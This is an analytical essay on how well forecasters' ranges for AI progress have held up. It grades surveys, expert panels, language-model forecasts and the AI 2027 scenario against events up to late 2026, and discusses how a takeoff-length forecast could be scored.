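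Revenue was the worst failure, and even the median forecast was wrong. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

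A forecaster might give a median revenue of $16 billion and an 80% range of $10 billion to $25.6 billion, a factor of 1.6 each way. Widening the range to a factor of 1.9 would raise the top to $30.4 billion, just enough to include the outcome, but would also lower the bottom to $8.4 billion without any reason to think revenue would be so low. Correcting the old starting figure would be better, because it would raise the median to about $22 billion and the top of the range to about $35 billion while keeping the factor of 1.6.

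People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The answers depend on where things stand at the end of the year.

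### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a continuing panel that surveys 339 experts monthly for their forecasts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its published results mostly compare medians with events, so they are more useful for judging whether forecasts were too high or too low than whether ranges were too narrow or too wide.

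The time-horizon question shows how quickly those medians can become outdated. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

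On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, reviewed this record in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

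| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

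Todd's figure of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33%, but both are well above what the experts expected for a year later. The date of 2054 is the median from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, so it doesn't show how many of them had allowed for a date as early as 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, so the actual date fell outside an 80% range, again on the early side.

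He counts the outcome as inside his range for three of his five forecasts. The other two forecasts were much too slow. The three include forecasts for the end of 2026 that still had two months to run when he counted. Five ranges are too few to judge calibration, but the direction of the misses is informative because other people erred in the same direction on the same questions.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. If only those two futures are likely, a median between them matches neither. A range that extends to both could still contain the outcome, but one that covers only the space around the median will probably miss it. He also says he was too slow to see that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 10% to 20% takes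 no longer than going from 2% to 4%. His forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

Similarly, Cotra's mid-January time-horizon forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). However, METR's measurements were too uncertain to show whether her range was also too narrow.

According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were the main group to err in the other direction, expecting progress slightly too soon. He suggests that interpreting "six months" from one of them as six to eighteen months would have worked well. This adjustment corrects for their optimism but doesn't test their ranges, because it treats their date as the earliest likely one and adds time only after it.

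### Ranges that disagree too much to be right

Sometimes a group's ranges are clearly too narrow before anyone knows the outcome. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, asked his readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, about what share of participants the best AI would beat in a programming contest, Carlini (2025) points out in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that no answer lay inside more than half of the ranges. At most half the readers could therefore be right, even though a range of "0 to 100%" was certain to contain the answer.

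Carlini found the same overconfidence on the other questions. A few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while another gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion. This test doesn't depend on how AI progresses, because it compares the ranges only with one another. It requires many forecasters, though, and can't show whose ranges are too narrow.

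At least one result points the other way. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* discusses a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts predicted when AI would achieve various feats, such as writing a high-school history essay. Only one of the 90% ranges that could be checked was wrong, because AI had not beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds in time. The essay calls this accuracy "mind-boggling" but then says that a second survey, in 2022, undermined confidence in the experts. One miss in a small set is what calibrated 90% ranges should produce, but very wide ranges could produce it too.

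### Ranges from language models

Language models now forecast events about as well as the best human forecasters, but their ranges are still too narrow in the tests that have measured them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the models' success on questions from data series and prediction markets. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by a margin well within what chance could produce. These rankings reward overall accuracy, which can improve while the ranges remain too narrow.

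In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested language models' ranges with FermiEval, a benchmark that asks for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained 63% of answers at a stated level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model's ranges reflect only part of its own distribution and leave out the tails. The models were small and are now well out of date, and the questions were about facts rather than the future.

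QuantSightBench tested larger models on real forecasts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of outcomes falling inside its 90% ranges, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%. Qin and Andriushchenko also asked for ranges without stating a probability level. Coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. When they asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, it added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million but gave no probability. A reader who takes such a range for a 90% one would expect one miss in ten, but the two models tested without a stated level missed about one in three. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the latest may have closed some of the gap.

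### How far to widen a range

The table lists corrections to a forecaster's new range, based on several of these records. Each correction assumes that the past medians were sound, that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the new range runs from one-fifth of its median to five times its median, at the same stated confidence level as the past ranges.

| Record | Stated level | Coverage | Width needed, on the log scale | Factor of five becomes |
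|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chiefs on the stock market | 80% | 36% | 2.7 times | 82 |
| Software developers on effort | 90% | about 65% | 1.8 times | 17 |
| AI Digest survey, revenue | 80% | 58% | 1.6 times | 13 |
| Best language model in QuantSightBench | 90% | 79% | 1.3 times | 8 |
| AI Digest survey, all seven questions | 80% | 77% | 1.06 times | 5.5 |

The finance chiefs' correction would give a takeoff forecast of twelve months a range from less than five days to 82 years. The AI Digest's overall correction would hardly change the original range, so the choice of track record matters more than any of the arithmetic.

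Disagreement among experts gives another way to estimate the correction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half the variation in its forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the rest to disagreement between experts. If variation means statistical variance, the combined distribution has twice the variance of a typical expert's, so it is √2, or about 1.4, times as wide. A reader who has only one forecaster's range, and no reason to trust that forecaster above the others, could reasonably widen it by about this much. On a log scale, this turns a factor of five either side of the median into nearly ten, so the range for a twelve-month median would run from a little over a month to almost ten years.

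When a range has no stated confidence level, Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments suggest that the person who gave it may have been much less than 90% sure of it. A reader could treat a "plausible" factor of five as holding about two times in three, which would leave a one-in-six chance of a takeoff longer than five years. Reading it as a 90% range and then widening it by the developers' 1.8 would give almost the same distribution. Widening the two-in-three range as well would correct for the same problem twice.

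One reason not to widen every range by the same amount is that some were already wide enough. In the AI Digest survey, the benchmark ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time. Making them 50% wider would have raised that to about 95% but made them less useful. A forecaster may also have widened the range before publishing it, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did with the output of their December 2025 model. A reader who doesn't know this and widens the range again will allow for the same error twice.

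Widening a range also doesn't correct a misplaced median. In most of the recent misses on AI capabilities, progress was faster than forecast, which is a reason to move a forecast earlier or extend only its fast end. But forecasters learn from such misses, as Todd did, so shifting an already updated forecast by last year's error may overcorrect. Errors in forecasting AI scores also don't show whether a takeoff forecast will be too early or too late. Scores can rise faster than expected while something else, such as the time experiments take, holds up research.

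Epstein and colleagues show when past results can be used to correct a model's ranges. They measured how far the true answers to 500 questions fell outside the models' ranges, then widened the ranges on another 500 questions accordingly. The widened ranges contained the true answer about as often as they were supposed to. The method guarantees this only if the new questions could have been swapped with the old ones without anyone noticing. Questions about next year's benchmark scores may come close to meeting that condition, but questions about an AI takeoff won't.

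## AI 2027's forecasts against events up to late 2026

*AI 2027* makes many dated predictions about 2025 and 2026, so its authors could start grading it long before any takeoff. They graded it in February and August 2026. Between January and November they also published four sets of revised forecasts, the last after a result that had a very low probability under their model.

### The February 2026 grading

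Lifland and Kokotajlo expressed each result as a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are keeping pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two to three months later, but OpenAI took six months to get there, so the multiplier is roughly between a third and a half.

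Their overall figure was about 65%, but the individual measures varied widely.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | growth on a central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |
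| Computing power | rapid growth | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | rising through 2025 | well behind |

AI 2027 clearly overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified. It predicted that the record would rise 13 percentage points from 72%, but the record rose only 2.5. The time-horizon result depends on which prediction the grader uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the corrected curve predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the team's original graph, which contained an error that made the curve rise too fast.

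The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted their 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. For example, if those seven had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had 0.5, the average over predictions would be 73% and the average over the five categories would be 60%.

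Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure, 65%, because they are mostly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not how much of it there will be. Their reason is sensible, but the choice moves the projected dates by most of a year. In the scenario, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 84%, from about May 2027 to July 2028. The team's own projection at 65%, which allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

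### Too kind or too harsh?

An outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, sounds much more favourable. It puts progress about one month behind the scenario, since the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But the scenario was only five months old at the end of August, so being one month behind means that five months' worth of predicted progress took six months. That is 83% of the predicted pace, and at that pace the end of the takeoff would slip by almost seven months.

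The February grading may have been too harsh on "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research. By early 2026 the team thought it had overestimated uplift at the start of the scenario. Suppose it had estimated uplift at 30% in April 2025 and predicted 50% a year later, while the true figures were 10% and 30%. Uplift would have risen by 20 points, as predicted, but a grader who used the original starting figure would record no progress.

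Other critics think the whole exercise is too generous. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizon is 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. The gap could exist because real work is messier than test tasks, in which case the gap needn't grow. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the slow growth continues, the good result on METR's tasks will be weak evidence of when AI can take over research.

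An average can also hide the one error that matters. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post quoted Scott Alexander's retrospective on an older forecast by Cotra. She was close on spending and the price of computing power, so her forecast would have looked good if graded item by item. But she assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to an improvement of less than four times, and 200% to more than 240 times.

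### The summer revisions to the grade

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added a note that newer data suggested progress at about 75% of the pace AI 2027 had forecast. In August it raised this estimate to 70 to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged. AI would automate coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the forecast pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

These figures aren't strictly comparable with February's 65%. The team had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-Bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had gone well. It had also begun to grade uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift for the public. So part of the change from 65% may come from these changes in grading rather than from the pace of AI progress.

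The August review also found clear misses outside the technical measures. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together and gives them priority for computing power in mid-2026, but the team had seen no sign of this. The largest quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The team wondered whether it had chosen a bad survey question, because AI did seem more prominent than a year earlier. The prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind was nearly right, as the actual gap was about seven months.

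### How the medians moved

In 2025 the team moved its forecasts later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the team's post about its December model, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the April 2025 models had. The table shows the forecasts for each milestone separately from December 2025 onward, with the April 2025 medians for comparison.

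| Milestone | Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | – | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Automated coder | Lifland | – | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| SAR | Kokotajlo | – | – | – | end of 2028 | during 2027 |
| SAR | Lifland | – | – | – | – | during 2027 |
| TED-AI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 | – | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
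| TED-AI | Lifland | about mid-2031 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 | – | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

(The team has also given mid-2032 for Lifland's January median for an automated coder. The 35 to 65% is the spread across all the authors of the November update.)

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first move back towards earlier dates. New models had continued the faster growth in time horizons seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate.

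In August the team added two other ways of estimating when coding would be automated, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue. The uplift method used Kokotajlo's estimates that AI was making engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, which gives an estimate of May 2028.

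All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder as January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's median was 15 months after publication, and his range ran from about a third of that time to three times it. Lifland's median was 41 months after publication, and his range ran from about a quarter of that time to thirteen times it.

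Since the August update, all the forecasts have described what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of the forecasters assumed no such slowdown. Some of the change in the forecasts between April and August could therefore come from clarifying this assumption.

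### The November surprise

On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the historical rate, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times that rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive of the team's model distributions, Kokotajlo's.

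The team announced its new forecasts five days later under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All the authors expected SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. They estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
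| Research uplift per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

These central estimates range from about three to about 19 months after mid-November. The earliest is also the least reliable. The team got it by running its model many times and discarding every run that didn't match METR's figure. Under Kokotajlo's settings, that leaves fewer than 40 runs in 1,000, all from the edge of the distribution. Discarding runs also doesn't correct any errors in the model's equations. When the team also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

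Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to adjust for a model's mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad his April 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder was later than his models' results. By November he expected SAR, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027. If it does, the original models' dates would look more accurate than his adjusted forecast.

A big revision doesn't by itself show bad calibration. Suppose he had given SAR a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A well-calibrated forecaster's probability could rise from 15% to 50% or more in up to three cases out of ten (0.15 / 0.5), so such a rise needn't be rare. The result that the model had given a less than 4% chance is a more serious test.

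### Was the range too narrow?

A result in the top 4% of a distribution falls outside its 90% range. If the distribution follows a bell curve on some suitable scale, such a result is at least 1.75 standard deviations above the median. A curve twice as wide would give a 19% chance of a result at least this high, so the result favours the wider curve by almost five to one. But a curve of the original width with a median one standard deviation higher would give a 23% chance, so a single result can't show whether the range was too narrow or the median too low.

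Bad luck is also possible, since results in the top 4% should happen about once in 25 forecasts. The team's model predicts many quantities, and people notice the surprising results. If ten of the predictions were independent, the chance of at least one result landing in its top 4% would be about a third. But the speed-up from AI is central to the team's account of a takeoff, not an obscure output that someone picked out afterwards.

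Nobody observed the 1.7 directly, which is the most important complication. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the update, points out that the public can check the growth in benchmark scores but has much less evidence for the 80%, which METR called a guess. Applying 80% to METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speed-up from AI of between 1.24 and 2.6.

Uncertainty of this kind greatly weakens the test. Suppose METR's method would give a figure of 1.7 or more 90% of the time when the true value is that high, and 15% of the time when it isn't. The chance of such a figure would be 18% under the original curve and 29% under one twice as wide, so the evidence for the wider curve would fall from nearly 5:1 to 1.6:1.

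Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the 80% is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 to explain (1.9 / 1.24). Tadepalli thinks this growth very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

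Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speed-ups in their work that reached twelvefold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3 in their work and 1.10 to 1.12 in overall progress. These figures are probably too low, because OpenAI asked researchers to compare the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true figures to be higher, but not much higher.

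The forecasters mostly blame their model. They considered changes to its parameters and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI close to the automated-coder level. The runs that matched METR's figure suggest another possibility. In the median run of that group, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026, which is better than the model usually produces.

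Some of this was foreseeable in August, when Brendan Halstead joined the forecasts. He noted early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on one set of tasks, and warned that some of the forecasting model's input data dated from December and might miss faster-than-usual progress in 2026.

The model was probably as wrong about the present as about the future. In August, the team's evidence on how much AI was speeding up coding ranged from 1.04 times in a METR study to four times in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and this speed-up was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November, the team calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. It can hardly have gone from far behind to far ahead in three months, so at least one of the two estimates must have been badly wrong.

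Even the five-month figure depends on the method. When the team reproduced the scenario with its model, the overall speed-up reached 1.7 in about April 2027. But the scenario itself gives a multiplier of 3 for January 2027. If algorithms account for half of all progress, the overall speed-up is 2 by then, so the scenario passes 1.7 in autumn 2026 and reality is roughly on schedule. The team's later date presumably allows for the delay that 凤凰网 describes, since a better algorithm improves an AI only once a company has used it in training.

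Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change of mind was in the right direction but overdue, since the AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Tadepalli's summary of the new forecasts, for example, gives the 35 to 65% range for TED-AI before 2028, then sums it up as the team predicting superintelligence in 2027.

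Forecasts of SAR will have a clear result at the end of 2027, if people can agree whether it has arrived. The result for TED-AI will do less to separate the forecasters. If TED-AI hasn't arrived by then, that will favour the author who gave it a 35% chance over the one who gave it 65%, but by less than two to one.

### What the pace so far says about the takeoff

The gradings cover the part of AI 2027 that its authors called more grounded, in which people still do most of the research. A pace of 65% describes how quickly AI is approaching the start of the takeoff. There is little reason to apply such a pace to the takeoff itself, because once AI does the research, the takeoff's length depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next, and the benchmark scores and revenues of 2025 don't measure that. If one did apply, a pace of 65% would stretch a twelve-month takeoff to 18 months,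 and a pace of 90% would stretch it to 13, both well within a factor of five.

METR's estimate is more relevant because it concerns that feedback directly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks while people are still involved. Tadepalli points out that it contains no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI, where most people with later forecasts expect delays. For instance, AI might need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. Someone who already expected a slow takeoff for that reason has learned little from METR's estimate about the slow end of the range.

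The forecasters' medians for the length of the takeoff have stayed much closer to the original than their dates for coding automation, which had become years later by February 2026. That month, Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff was about one year and Lifland's about two. In August, Halstead adjusted both ends of the range. He thought that once AI speeds up chip production, a stretch of more than five years from automated coder to TED-AI becomes quite unlikely, so he gave each simulation an equal chance of a two-year limit, a five-year limit, a ten-year limit or none. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, in case research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out. Both changes narrow the range, but they are judgements that can't yet be checked against a real takeoff.

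### When the factor of five could resolve

The range can't be tested until AI can mostly do a research engineer's job, and people may disagree about when that happens. The table shows the effect of different start dates.

| Start of the takeoff | End, if five times faster | End, at the median | End, if five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | mid-December 2026 | October 2027 | October 2031 |
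| January 2027, as in the scenario | mid-March 2027 | January 2028 | January 2032 |
| November 2027, Kokotajlo's August median for an automated coder | mid-January 2028 | November 2028 | November 2032 |
| January 2030, Lifland's August median for the same | mid-March 2030 | January 2031 | January 2035 |

If the starting condition is met in early 2027, any takeoff that ends between mid-March 2027 and early 2032 would fall within the range. A takeoff too slow for the range would become apparent only in early 2032.

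One could reasonably argue for the first row. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI writes their experimental code and monitors their experiments, and some give AI agents ten ideas at once to build and test. But one could also argue that AI is still helping with the job rather than doing most of it. The team's later milestones are easier to check because they depend on what a company would give up. An automated coder exists when the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Surveys like OpenAI's could track how close companies are to that point.

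The end of the takeoff is just as vague. Suppose the takeoff starts in January 2027, AI overtakes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in mid-2031, and it becomes far better than everyone at everything in 2033. The takeoff would have lasted four and a half years by the first standard, which is inside the range, and at least six by the second, which is outside it. "All tasks" might include physical work, which could take longer still. Better tests may not settle such disputes, since Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure.

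A deliberate pause would make scoring harder. Suppose the takeoff began in January 2027, governments stopped it for two years, and it ended in January 2033. A scorer who counted all six calendar years would record a miss, while one who counted only the four years of actual development would record a hit. A third could apply the assumption that the team adopted in August 2026, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and declare the forecast void. We can't tell from the April 2025 sentence which of them is right.

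This is a real possibility. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and if they succeed, their forecast may never resolve. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that forecasters have a much worse record on these than on technical progress. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of the years up to 2026 was mostly right about technical progress but mostly wrong about politics.

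Pauses would also make the scored cases unrepresentative. Governments are more likely to intervene in a takeoff that looks alarmingly fast than in a slow one. If scorers discard every forecast that a pause interrupted, they will tend to remove the fast takeoffs, and the remaining cases will make takeoffs look slower than they would have been without intervention.
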